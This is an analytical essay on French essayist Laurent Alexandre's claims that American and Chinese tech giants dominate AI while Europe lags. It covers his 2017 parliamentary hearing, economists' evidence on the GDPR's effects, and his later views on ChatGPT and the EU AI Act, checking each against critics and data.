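# Laurent Alexandre on AI geopolitics: American and Chinese technology giants and a lagging Europe

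## Who Laurent Alexandre is, and his warning to the French parliament in 2017

Laurent Alexandre is a French surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist who argues that American and Chinese technology companies will dominate an economy that runs on artificial intelligence (AI). He says Europe has no companies of comparable size, so it gives away its data, loses its specialists and buys AI from abroad. He warns that Europe will grow poorer and lose control over its own affairs unless it builds its own AI industry and reforms its schools.

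Alexandre trained as a urological surgeon, then took degrees at Sciences Po, at the business school HEC and at ENA, which trained France's senior civil servants. According to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014), he founded the consumer health site Doctissimo in 2000 and sold it eight years later to the Lagardère group for 139 million euros. In 2010, according to the same profile, he bought DNAVision, a Belgian company that sequences DNA. The profile also describes him as close to transhumanism, a movement that favours using science and technology to improve human beings. His early books dealt with ageing and cancer, and according to Aspen France he became interested in AI and its effects on education later. In *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences", 2017), he contrasted human intelligence with artificial intelligence and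 asked what schools should become.

Alexandre writes about AI as an essayist and columnist, and has no standing as a researcher in the field. He also likes to provoke, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste* notes that the French press calls him *clivant* (divisive). Both his lack of standing and his taste for provocation showed when he faced a room of computer scientists in January 2017.

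### The vocabulary, and a worry older than his

French debate on the subject relies on two acronyms. GAFAM stands for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft; GAFA, which Alexandre used in 2017, leaves out Microsoft. BATX stands for Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, the Chinese companies that commentators usually compare with the American ones. A "digital colony" is a region that exports its data and imports the digital services and AI made from such data. Technological sovereignty is a state's or the EU's ability to make or freely choose the technologies it depends on.

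Others had compared Europe to a colony before Alexandre did. As Julien Nocetti recounts in *L’Europe reste-t-elle une « colonie numérique » des États-Unis ?* (2021), the French Senate published a report in March 2013, three months before Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance, in which Catherine Morin-Desailly warned that Europe could become a colony of the digital world. The risk came partly from Europe's poorly integrated digital market, a lack of money for start-ups, and disagreements among member states. It also came from American strength, including the financial and technological power of the Californian platforms and the reach of American law beyond American borders.

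Nocetti, who teaches at the Saint-Cyr military academy, argues that Europeans mostly define sovereignty by listing what they lack, so they learn what they depend on but much less about what they should build. The same point applies to Alexandre. Nocetti also treats "digital colony" as one of two competing readings. The other gives weight to the European Commission's efforts on data protection, digital taxation and the transparency of algorithms. On AI, his own figures support the gloomier reading, since half of the world's roughly 4,500 AI companies in 2019 operated in the United States and a third in China.

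### The speech of 19 January 2017

OPECST, the office of deputies and senators that assesses scientific and technological choices for both chambers, held the hearing at the Palais du Luxembourg, the seat of the Senate. The office had been studying AI since the previous year. In a note to the transcript published by the Assemblée nationale, it says 97,182 people watched live on Facebook, a record for the Senate. Few parliamentarians were in the room that afternoon, and Alexandre complained about it.

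Before Alexandre spoke, Henri Verdier, the French state's director for digital affairs, had opened the round table by citing Morin-Desailly's fear that France would become a digital colony of the United States. Verdier was fairly calm about this. He said France was only two or three years behind in big data and had mathematicians, engineering schools, industrial groups and a centralised state that could act as a customer.

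Alexandre was alarmed about weak AI, which performs tasks without any awareness of itself, and about who would govern it and profit from it. He set aside strong AI, meaning a machine with a mind of its own that might endanger humanity, and in the discussion afterwards he said it was several centuries away. He called France a third-world country in this field. He said it exported specialists and imported AI, which 65 million French people did 180 times a day on their phones. He concluded that the country had already lost its digital sovereignty.

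His explanation centered on data, which AI needs in large quantities to develop. He cited a recent study, which he did not name, in which a bad algorithm with plenty of data beat a good algorithm with little. The large platforms have billions of users, and Europe has no platform of that kind. Users also supply this data for free. By his count, people upload ten billion photographs a day to Facebook and its sister services, which improves the AI of the companies that own them. He called these users, himself included, the "useful idiots" of AI, a phrase he attributed to Lenin.

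Alexandre then turned from data to money. He contrasted traditional companies, which stay in one trade, with companies that master AI, which can move from one trade to another. Nissan makes cars and Danone makes yoghurt, but Baidu, the Chinese search company, was moving into self-driving cars. Alexandre spoke of a "black hole of value" that pulls wealth towards companies like Baidu. He said the 55 employees of the messaging service WhatsApp had created 23 billion dollars of value in four years, twice as much as the 130,000 workers of the carmaker PSA had in a century. That comparison holds only for market valuations, which reflect what investors expected each company to earn and leave out the cars PSA had built and the wages and taxes it had paid. Still, valuations help determine which companies can buy others, which was closer to his point. Without platforms on the American and Chinese scale,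 he said, France would be "the Zimbabwe of 2080".

Alexandre said little about China. He named the BATX alongside the GAFA and said that people in the Asia-Pacific region thought everything was permitted in biotechnology and AI, but Baidu's cars were his only Chinese business example. His examples of phones, photographs and WhatsApp were all American. Other speakers that day said more about China. The entrepreneur Gilles Babinet, who advised the European Commission on digital matters, said that China might already have overtaken the United States in AI investment. Yves Demazeau, president of the French association for AI, was surprised that everyone kept talking about the GAFA when the Chinese and Japanese governments had both launched national programmes in 2016.

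### Schools and the state

At least half of the speech was about work and education, and Alexandre argued from elementary economics. He said AI would soon cost next to nothing compared with human intelligence. When a good becomes free, its substitutes lose their market and its complements rise in price. Unskilled labour, he said, is a substitute for AI and highly skilled labour is a complement, so a country's wealth depends on how many of its people can work with AI and how few compete against it. He thought French schools were very late to grasp this, unlike those in Singapore, Vietnam or Korea. He predicted that by 2050 everyone who did not complement AI would be unemployed or in a subsidised job.

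He then complicated his own rule by arguing that robots are expensive and mostly replace manual workers, whereas AI without a robot is cheap and can replace professionals. He expected it to surpass the best radiologists before 2030. If so, a long education gives no sure protection, and designing a school curriculum that makes people "complementary to AI" is harder than his speech suggested. He was firmer in opposing a universal basic income, which he called "suicidal" because it would leave people on an allowance when the state should be retraining them.

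Alexandre said little in the speech about what the state should do about the GAFA and the BATX. He asked for decades of reform in schools and vocational training, a reassertion of sovereignty, and public education about the platforms, citing a poll in which half of French people, and 68 per cent of the young, would gladly entrust their health data to the GAFA. He proposed no budget and no industrial programme. Bertrand Braunschweig, of the computing research institute Inria, had been more concrete that morning, saying that France needed to mobilise at least a billion euros over ten years from public and private sources.

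Alexandre also called for good governance and international regulation of AI, and asked how society would organise its "police". He did not blame European law for Europe's weakness in the speech, though the EU had adopted the GDPR, the data-protection law he would later attack, the year before. Jean-Daniel Kant, a computer scientist at the Université Pierre-et-Marie-Curie, did observe that new EU rules on explaining automated decisions would slow the use of neural networks in such decisions. But he was praising the EU for reacting quickly, since a person refused a bank loan has a right to know why.

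### The replies

When Alexandre had finished, Dominique Gillot, the senator in the chair, said, "We are speechless." Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who presided over the government's advisory council on employment, was struck by "so many certainties" about a subject she found very uncertain. Alexandre had accused her council of underestimating AI. Its new report estimated that automation seriously threatened less than 10 per cent of jobs, and expected half of all jobs to change considerably. She argued that the speed at which technology spreads depends on profitability and social choices as much as on feasibility. Engineers had known for years how to automate supermarket checkouts, she said, and the cashiers were still there. She added that some people had an interest in exaggerating the pace, because investors pay for breakthroughs within two years and not for doubts. Alexandre answered that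 he had called the future unpredictable and had no certainties, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast about 100 per cent of a group of people in 2050.

Jean-Claude Heudin, who directed a school of internet and multimedia studies, agreed that the GAFA owed their advantage to access to data, the premise on which most of Alexandre's argument depends. He said that even mediocre algorithms with abundant data did far better than very good ones with poor data. But he denied that France was a desert. It had first-rate research and dynamic companies, he said, even if Yann LeCun, the French pioneer of neural networks, had gone to Facebook. Heudin thought Alexandre was saying that France had already lost the battle, and hoped to disagree with him. Alexandre denied having said so, but said that the outcome was still in doubt and there was no time to waste.

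The sharpest objections came from Jean Ponce, head of computer science at the École normale supérieure, who said that some of Alexandre's "peremptory declarations" could not go unchallenged. Ponce said it was untrue that bad algorithms with good data were the better choice, a claim that would make LeCun shudder, or that France was a third-world country in AI. Alexandre responded with a narrower claim. He said he had never denied French potential, only that France was a massive net importer, because Google owned Android, Apple owned iOS, and 99 per cent of the AI that French people consumed reached them through those two systems. Ponce replied that Android was an operating system and, as far as he knew, had nothing to do with AI.

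Ponce had the better argument in that exchange. An app that runs on an iPhone may contain AI from anywhere, or none, so ownership of the phone's software is poor evidence of who makes the AI, and Alexandre gave no source for his 99 per cent. On the larger question, the two men agreed more than they seemed to. Ponce himself attributed the recent leap in neural networks to more data and large computing capacity, and the big platforms had plenty of both. He also had direct knowledge of the export of brains that Alexandre described, having told the morning session that American companies competed so hard for his best students that French laboratories struggled to keep them.

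There was disagreement over how much harm the export did. Delphine Reyre of Facebook said that the company's Paris laboratory, with 25 researchers, kept French scientists in the country, brought some home and attracted foreigners, and that Facebook published nearly all its work openly. Patrick Albert, a veteran of the French software industry, was worried that three speakers at a session on France's strategy represented US-based multinationals.

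Unlike Alexandre, who thought Europe needed platforms as large as the American and Chinese ones, Babinet thought Europe could no longer compete on quantity. He wanted it to compete on its way of doing science, with open-source software, contributions from outside the universities and closer ties between research and business. Alexei Grinbaum, of the French atomic energy commission, asked the minister for digital affairs, Axelle Lemaire, about her European vision, since one country alone might not have enough data to rival the United States. She did not address the question in her reply. She had told the hearing earlier that France could either consume AI or supply it, and that working groups on a national strategy would start the next day.

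### What the parliamentary office concluded

OPECST adopted its report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, on 14 March 2017. Its rapporteurs, Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot, shared much of Alexandre's diagnosis. They wrote that private companies, American and potentially Chinese, dominated AI research. They saw an accelerating shift to a global economy ruled by platforms, and a risk that this would redistribute political power worldwide. They noted that foreign buyers were acquiring French start-ups and that researchers were leaving. But they also thought the French underestimated their own "considerable" assets, a judgement closer to Heudin's than to Alexandre's.

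Several of their fifteen proposals address the concerns he had raised. The rapporteurs wanted European champions in AI and robotics, an ambitious policy of lifelong training, computing lessons in primary and secondary schools that included AI, and at least one French research centre of international rank. Their first proposal was to avoid constraining AI research too heavily by law and to make any rules European or international where possible. Neither the summary nor the list of proposals mentions Alexandre or uses the phrase "digital colony".

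The report's last proposal urges vigilance about alarmist uses of the idea of AI. De Ganay and Gillot aimed this proposal, and the word "demystified" in the title, at science fiction and an open letter of January 2015 rather than at Alexandre. The letter's signatories had warned of AI's potential dangers, in the rapporteurs' view without serious argument. Alexandre had dismissed the same fears in his opening minutes. On economic dependence, the office made a milder version of his case, with no date for Europe's ruin and no cost for the champions it wanted. The government had launched an initiative called France IA in January 2017 and announced a national plan for AI in March, which the rapporteurs thought came too late to be included in the existing national research strategies.

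## 2018 to 2022: the argument about data and the case against the GDPR

About a year after the hearing, Alexandre added European law to his explanation of Europe's weakness, in an interview with Alain Bloëdt, editor-in-chief of the European centre-left magazine The Progressive Post. The interview is undated but probably took place in spring 2018, because the two men discussed a digital tax that the European Commission had proposed that March, and Alexandre spoke of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from 25 May, as still to come.

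### From data to the welfare state

Put in order, his answers make an argument in five steps:

1. AI learns by processing masses of data.
2. Whoever holds the data therefore leads. GAFAM and BATX hold it, which makes them "the new masters of the global economy".
3. Europe has no equivalent of GAFAM.
4. Taxing or regulating foreign companies does not create one.
5. A region that consumes AI without producing it cannot pay for its welfare state.

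Hardly anyone disputed the first step. But *Rapport d'information sur la stratégie européenne pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Gattolin, Kern and colleagues, 2019), written for the French Senate, described data as only one of three pillars of AI, alongside computing power and algorithms, so a company with data alone would not lead. Olivier Ezratty, a French technology consultant, went further in *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, on his blog Opinions Libres. He was criticising a government-commissioned report of March 2018, but his point applies to Alexandre too. He wrote that data is worth little without products that people use worldwide and a company able to build them. On that view, Google has so much data because it succeeded, and Europe could not catch up by collecting more.

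The third step of Alexandre's argument was well supported. The economist Laurence Boone, in *Quelle place pour l'Europe dans le numérique de demain ?*, notes for a debate in 2018, quoted "the controversial Laurent Alexandre" on Europe as a digital colony and added figures he had not given. The French search engine Qwant had 0.6 per cent of its home market. The French cloud company OVH hoped for revenue of 1 billion euros in 2020, whereas Amazon's cloud business had already taken in 18 billion dollars in 2017. Boone's explanation was broader than Alexandre's and included problems older than the GDPR: European start-ups had to conquer 28 national markets with different languages and rules, European venture funds were small, and American companies hired away the best researchers.

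The fourth step was his answer to a question about the digital tax. The Commission wanted to levy 3 per cent on certain revenues of large digital companies, but member states could not agree, and France passed its own 3 per cent tax in July 2019. Alexandre favoured making GAFAM pay, since they avoided tax so easily, but said this would not give Europe a GAFAM of its own. That is true, although the tax was meant to make the companies pay a fairer share, and a government could spend the proceeds on the research he wanted.

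He gave the least support for the fifth step. A country can import AI and pay for its hospitals by exporting aircraft or medicines, and the imported AI may make the country's companies more productive. His conclusion follows only if AI companies capture most of the profit in those other industries, the "black hole of value" he had described in 2017. He offered no figures for this, but he named three European companies.

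### Nokia, Total and Airbus

Alexandre said that Nokia once had half of the global market, and that Europe then "abandoned the entire electronics data industry" to California, China and Korea. Nokia did sell about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, though its share of all mobile phones peaked closer to 40 per cent. Charles-Édouard Bouée, head of the consultancy Roland Berger, similarly told Gattolin and colleagues that Europe had champions in mobile telephony and lost them when smartphones arrived. But Nokia lost to better phones and software years before the GDPR, so its fall is weak evidence about data and no evidence about regulation. Europe had not abandoned electronics either, and the same senators heard from STMicroelectronics, the world's second-largest producer of microcontrollers, the small processors inside cars and machines.

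Alexandre also said that the oil company Total had just entrusted its exploration to Google because it could not develop equally good AI itself. Total had signed an agreement with Google's cloud business in April 2018 to jointly develop AI for analysing geological data. Total still did the exploring, but it had turned to an American company for the AI, which was the part that mattered to Alexandre.

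He did not explain what Airbus relied on Google for. The company had decided that spring to move its staff from Microsoft's office software to Google's. If he meant that deal, Airbus was replacing one American supplier with another, and the change had little to do with AI.

### Why a privacy law might favour the giants

The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as the person's consent, and only for a purpose stated in advance. The organisation must collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure, answer people who ask to see or erase their data, and document all of this. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

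Alexandre told Bloëdt that the law would worsen Europe's underdevelopment and hold back European companies more than any member of GAFAM or BATX. He said the giants had "an army of lawyers and lobbyists" and would survive.

If much of the cost of compliance is fixed, it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. In a hypothetical case where every company must spend 1 million euros on lawyers, software and a data protection officer, that is 20 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in 5 million euros a year and 0.001 per cent for one that takes in 100 billion.

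Actual GDPR costs rise with company size. The trade site ITPro gave survey estimates of 1.7 million dollars for small and medium-sized firms and 70 million for large ones in *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies*. Even 70 million would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the giant's revenue in the example, so the burden is still proportionally heavier for the small company.

This argument is about company size, however, while Alexandre's was about nationality. The GDPR covers any company that processes the data of people in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a survey of the economic research by France's data-protection authority, concludes that the law therefore puts European companies and their competitors on equal terms. That is too generous, because an American start-up can grow at home before it deals with the GDPR, while a French one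 has to comply from its first customer. Still, a small American firm selling in Europe faces the same problem as a small French one, and large European companies such as SAP and Airbus can also afford lawyers.

### What economists measured

The best evidence for Alexandre's argument concerns investment. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2021) found that European technology ventures completed fewer deals and raised less money after May 2018 than ventures elsewhere, particularly if they were new or worked with data. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) then separated the investors by origin. It compared deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019, before and after the law applied, so that trends common to both would cancel out. Relative to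 American ventures, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 per cent and the amounts by 13.15 per cent. For deals by EU investors, the falls were 12.98 and 4.50 per cent, neither statistically significant.

So American investors became more cautious about Europe, at least for the first year and a half. That probably hurt, because Europe had little venture capital of its own. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. But the GDPR can explain little of Europe's lag, because reversing a fall of a fifth in one group's deals would not come close to tripling European venture investment.

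The most dramatic figures, which are for mobile apps, are less reliable. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 per cent. The researchers attributed both changes to the law.

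Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, replied that Google itself had been clearing apps from the Play Store. It announced new technical requirements for apps in December 2017 and was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store had no similar drop.

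Kollnig and Binns make it very hard to believe that the GDPR removed a third of all apps, though they accept that it may have made some unviable. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These losses are real, but they fell on developers in general and do not show that Europeans suffered more than Americans.

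The most direct test of Alexandre's claim about the giants is what happened to the suppliers that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 leading websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers and drop the small ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues also found that most suppliers lost market share after the GDPR while Google gained.

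That is close to what Alexandre predicted, but only part of it lasted. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018 and persisted only among advertising suppliers. In *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues found that Google and Facebook still dominated user tracking in mobile apps, and they could not detect an effect of the law on how trackers were distributed. The GDPR may have helped the giants in advertising, but they were already dominant without it.

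### Did the harm appear?

Economists still disagree about the overall cost of the GDPR. The CNIL cites a 2024 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente in which the profits of EU technology firms fell by only 2.1 per cent and their sales did not fall. It adds that researchers have studied the law's costs far more than its benefits. The CNIL enforces the GDPR in France, so it has an interest in the answer, but this criticism is fair.

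Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), also expected to find modest effects and gave their review the working title "Much Ado about Little?". They concluded instead that the law was significantly harming innovation in Europe, even after discounting several well-known papers as flawed. Much of their evidence comes from surveys of German businesses. In 2024, 52 per cent of respondents to the digital industry association Bitkom said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. The economic research centre ZEW put the share at 24 per cent among firms in the information economy.

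Surveys record what managers blame for failed projects, and a privacy law is easy to blame. Researchers at ZEW examined German firms' sales up to 2020 and found no fall in total innovation, but they did find a small shift from products new to the market towards products new only to the firm. Smaller and younger firms accounted for most of the shift. It could matter a great deal if it continued for ten years, but nobody has measured whether it did.

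Privacy campaigners reject Alexandre's argument. Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer at the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net, told a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026 that businesses had feared the GDPR would stifle innovation, but that it had not. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2026), he said the problem was that authorities did not apply it. His association had brought complaints against the large platforms in 2018 on behalf of 10,000 people. Most of the complaints were still pending in Ireland, where many American companies have their European headquarters. A court in Luxembourg had just annulled a fine of more than 740 million euros against Amazon on procedural grounds, while accepting that the company had broken the rules.

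Riekeles and Ryan (2025) make the same case in *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*. They warn that Europe is heading for "digital vassalage", much as Alexandre had spoken of "vassalisation", but they think the GDPR is the way out. The law forbids a company from collecting data for one purpose and using it for an unrelated one. They argue that if regulators enforced that rule alone, every American giant would in effect have to break up, and European firms would have room to grow.

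No regulator has tried this, so their prediction is as untested as his was in 2018. There is also reason for caution, because Johnson and colleagues found that concentration lasted longest in advertising, the part of the market that regulators watched most closely. Websites worried about fines seem to have stayed with the big companies. Riekeles and Ryan could answer that they want regulators to pursue Google and Meta themselves, rather than frighten the websites that use them.

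The campaigners' examples support half of what Alexandre said. A giant that breaks the rules, hires good lawyers and has its fine annulled is using the advantage he described, while a small company complies because it can't take the risk. But the campaigners disagree with him about what follows. He took the weakness of European regulators as a given and concluded that only companies of Europe's own would help.

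### His remedies, and the French plan of March 2018

Alexandre told Bloëdt that Europe must "launch the technological war on GAFAM and BATX", with more money for research and universities. He also wanted leaders with technical training, because he thought the current political elite did not understand data or its economics. But he saw no easy way to get them, since people who understood AI could earn millions in the private sector and had little reason to sit in the European Parliament.

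Alexandre thought both political camps were technophobic. In his view, the right feared transhumanism and what AI and synthetic biology would do to human reproduction, while the left disliked an economy that produced billionaires and inequality, and worried about the trade unions. Asked which side would move first, he answered that neither would. This is partly unfair to the left, because a person can object to how a technology's profits are distributed without fearing the technology. He returned to the subject of politics in 2019 in *Will AI Kill Democracy Too?*, a book written with Jean-François Copé, a former leader of the French centre-right.

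France already had one counterexample to his remark about parliaments. Cédric Villani, a mathematician with a Fields Medal, had won a seat in the Assemblée nationale in 2017, and he wrote the report on AI that Ezratty criticised. President Emmanuel Macron announced a national strategy based on the report at the end of March 2018, with 1.5 billion euros to spend by 2022. That was well above the billion over ten years that Bertrand Braunschweig of Inria had asked for at the 2017 hearing, but small next to foreign plans. European Scientist's *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox* compared it with 13 billion euros of Chinese investment between 2016 and 2019 and 15 billion dollars promised by Alibaba alone.

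Villani agreed with Alexandre about data and put a European data policy first. He also wanted better pay for researchers, to slow their departure, and a network of four to six institutes to connect public research with business. But he did not accept that Europe needed its own GAFAM. According to Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), France and Europe would not necessarily find their place through a "European Google" and had to invent their own model. Much of that model was about ethics. Alexandre wanted a technological war, but the government welcomed new AI laboratories from Google DeepMind and Samsung.

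Ezratty thought the plan would produce neither ethical nor industrial leadership. He counted 113 of the 135 proposals as dealing with the use of AI and its market inside France, which is far too small a market to produce a world leader. He had mixed feelings about the foreign laboratories, which could attract capital but would also push up salaries and bring dangerous competitors into the country.

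Alexandre told European Scientist that France was making "real progress", a year after calling it a third-world country in AI, but he said the level of thinking in the EU was "rock bottom". The Commission published its own AI strategy around the same time, in April 2018. It later proposed 2.5 billion euros for AI in the EU budget for 2021 to 2027, which Boone thought was probably too little.

The French plan did most for research, support for which Alexandre had requested, and least for industry, which he thought would be decisive. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit office, found that the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, had started a public policy on AI but addressed only some of the issues identified in March 2018. The government announced a second phase at the end of 2021 to spread AI through the economy, and carried out most of it from 2023.

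## 2023 and 2024: ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Alexandre revised his 2017 book around it, publishing *La Guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* ("The War of Intelligences in the Age of ChatGPT") in 2023. The falling cost of AI, which he had used in 2017 to discuss jobs and schools, became central to his argument. Olivier Jehin translated passages of the book in a critical review for Agence Europe, *La guerre des intelligences*. In them, Alexandre wrote that AI was becoming almost free, while biological intelligence remained rare, slow to produce and very expensive. He expected a "cognitive crisis" to follow, and thought that control of ChatGPT gave OpenAI and Microsoft "a huge amount of power".

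Alexandre also repeated his argument about data, including the phrase "useful idiots", and wrote that Europe lacked "the gigantic databases needed to educate" AI. ChatGPT fits this argument badly. OpenAI had no social network or search engine when it built ChatGPT. It trained its models largely on text from the public web, which a European company could also have collected, and it beat Google to the market although Google had far more data about users. OpenAI's advantages were its engineers and the money and computing power it got from Microsoft. Europe was short of these too, so Alexandre's conclusion that Europe lagged still holds, but for a different reason.

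Nearly free intelligence also weakens his claim that AI drains wealth from the countries that import it, because they would pay little for it. They would still lack control, since a foreign company decides what the system answers and who may use it. Alexandre saw this danger. He compared generative AI to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*, and wrote of the great powers' bargaining over the century that "we are not at the negotiating table, we are on it". He also gave China a much larger part than in his 2017 speech. He put its share of world research spending at 23 per cent, up from 2 per cent in 1995, and wanted Europe to rearm against Chinese military AI.

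Jehin agreed that Europe was far behind. But he found that Alexandre often presented personal beliefs as science and supported them with inadequate data, for example on climate change. He also noticed a gap in Alexandre's argument about sovereignty. Alexandre called the state's focus on justice and defence obsolete and wanted it to focus on reducing differences in intelligence. Jehin asked who would then run justice and defence. If robots did, Europe would have to buy them and become dependent, or pay for massive research to build them.

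### A talk to the National Rally

On 19 June 2023 Alexandre spoke in Paris at a conference organised by members of the European Parliament from the National Rally, Marine Le Pen's nationalist party. The Patriots for Europe Foundation, a party foundation, edited the proceedings, *Relever le défi de l’intelligence artificielle en Europe*, and continued editing them after the event. In the printed talk Alexandre says ChatGPT was released a year earlier, though it had been out for less than seven months when he spoke, and a caption beside the text describes events of November 2023.

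He set out four scenarios for AI:

1. Progress hits a "glass ceiling" a little above GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.
2. Progress is fast but stops short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that surpasses people in every dimension.
3. AI reaches that level. He said most experts favoured this scenario.
4. Superintelligence arrives, millions of times more intelligent than the human brain. He said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was absolutely convinced this would happen before 2032.

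Later models have gone well past GPT-4, which rules out the first scenario. Alexandre thought AGI was probably only a few years away. In 2017 he had said strong AI was several centuries off. By that he meant a machine with a mind of its own, which is different from AGI, but he plainly had come to expect much faster progress.

His figures are less reliable. He said that GPT-4 had an IQ of 155, higher than 99.989 per cent of French people, and that only 20,000 of them scored higher. The percentage is about right for that IQ, but in a population of 68 million it leaves roughly 7,500 people, not 20,000. He also said that ChatGPT was gaining three IQ points a month. At that rate it would have reached about 280 by December 2026, which is meaningless because IQ ranks people against each other and nobody scores anywhere near that level.

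Alexandre then went through possible responses, joking that if France banned AI, its children would have Mandarin as their first language and French as an optional regional one. This is an argument against a ban by France or Europe alone, which would leave AI development to China, but not against all the major powers stopping together.

The last response on his list was to enhance human brains with implants or embryo selection. The printed text adds that this is not a viable solution for humanity. Those words may be the editors', since Jehin thought the book published that year leaned towards genetic selection. A nearby passage praising the party's "line of balance" between transhumanists and their opponents also reads like a party statement.

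Alexandre asked whether the EU protected its members from growing weaker against China or was "a weight in the technological struggle", but he left the question open. The volume's editors criticised the EU in their introduction to a later part, writing of the "restrictive madness of Brussels". Alexandre did not mention the AI Act in the printed talk or the debate that followed, although the European Parliament had adopted its position on the draft five days earlier.

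Alexandre said his hosts, the National Rally, thought about AI more than any other party, because the left had turned against economic growth and President Macron's supporters feared that AI would set off a second wave of yellow-vest protests. As evidence, he said that Jordan Bardella, the party's president, had raised his hand when asked who used GPT-4 every day. Only about a quarter of the room used it at all. Macron's government had by then been running a national AI strategy for five years, so his comparison between the parties is hard to accept.

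Alexandre said Europe could still catch up, but that it would take a great deal of work. He complained that France spent 2.2 per cent of its national income on research, against 3.1 per cent in the United States and Germany, and paid its public AI specialists less than 4,000 euros a month when the best French experts could earn a million euros a year elsewhere. The French government could have changed these budgets and salaries without EU approval.

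### Olivier Rey's reply

The philosopher Olivier Rey, who debated Alexandre that day, accepted that Europe had to compete. He recalled that Britain used its technical superiority to force opium on China in the nineteenth century, and said that any society that stayed out of AI risked the same domination.

But Rey also saw a danger at home, arguing that people who leave a task to a machine gradually lose the ability to do it. He mentioned that 70 per cent of young Americans were unfit for military service and that the average IQ in Western countries had been falling for 20 years. Both trends are weak evidence about AI, because they began long before ChatGPT and have other possible causes.

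His point about judgement was better. ChatGPT could correctly state Fermat's last theorem, a result about whole numbers. When asked for Fermat's "middle theorem", which does not exist, it made one up: there is always a prime number between two consecutive whole numbers. This is obviously false, since there are no whole numbers between consecutive ones, but a pupil who always asks the machine may not check.

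The two men disagreed most about schools. Alexandre wanted children to spend at least an hour a day on GPT-4 to master such tools. Rey wanted to keep children away from AI until they had learned to concentrate and knew enough to judge its answers. He cited the screen-free schools that some Silicon Valley parents choose. Alexandre replied that such schools were rare, and that he too wanted children to read widely, since technical knowledge went out of date in less than five years. This narrowed their disagreement to the age at which children should start using AI and the hours they should spend on it, and neither man cited a study on these points.

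Rey also doubted that machines would make skilled manual work disappear. Alexandre had just predicted that within a few years there would be window-cleaning robots that could discuss Leibniz. Rey had watched metalworkers at the naval shipyard in Cherbourg use hammers to finish the curved plates of nuclear submarines to the millimetre.

### "An immense gift"

Alexandre's best-documented comment on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is short and unspecific. He made it in an interview with Paul Lusseau, *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, in Revue Politique et Parlementaire. The interview is undated but probably took place in 2024, because Alexandre cited the number of rockets launched in 2023. He called the Act "a blessing for American players" and "an immense gift" to Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. He said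 the Act would widen the gap between California and Europe, because Europe would "regulate and castrate its innovators" while America kept its lead.

He did not name any duty in the Act or estimate what it would cost. He also did not list any Chinese company among the winners, though he had said in 2018 that the GDPR would hold back European companies more than GAFAM or BATX.

He also said that many people who called for a pause in AI, such as Elon Musk, had fallen behind and wanted time to catch up. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of the Act as a gift, because if slowing AI helps those who are behind, it ought to help Europe. The two remarks are consistent only if the Act slows Europeans more than Americans. That is possible, because American start-ups can put off complying with the Act, as they can with the GDPR, until they sell in Europe.

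### What the Act requires

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. *Risk levels*, a guide by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

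| Category | Example | What the Act does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Bans the use | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Models behind chatbots | Requires documentation, plus risk assessment and safety measures for the most advanced | 2 August 2025 |
| High risk, stand-alone | Hiring, credit assessment | Sets strict requirements | 2 December 2027 (first planned for 2 August 2026) |
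| High risk, inside regulated products | Medical devices | Sets strict requirements | 2 August 2028 (first planned for 2 August 2027) |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Adds no specific duties | – |

For another group of systems, companies only have to be transparent with users. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), companies whose image or text generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the transparency rules for synthetic content.

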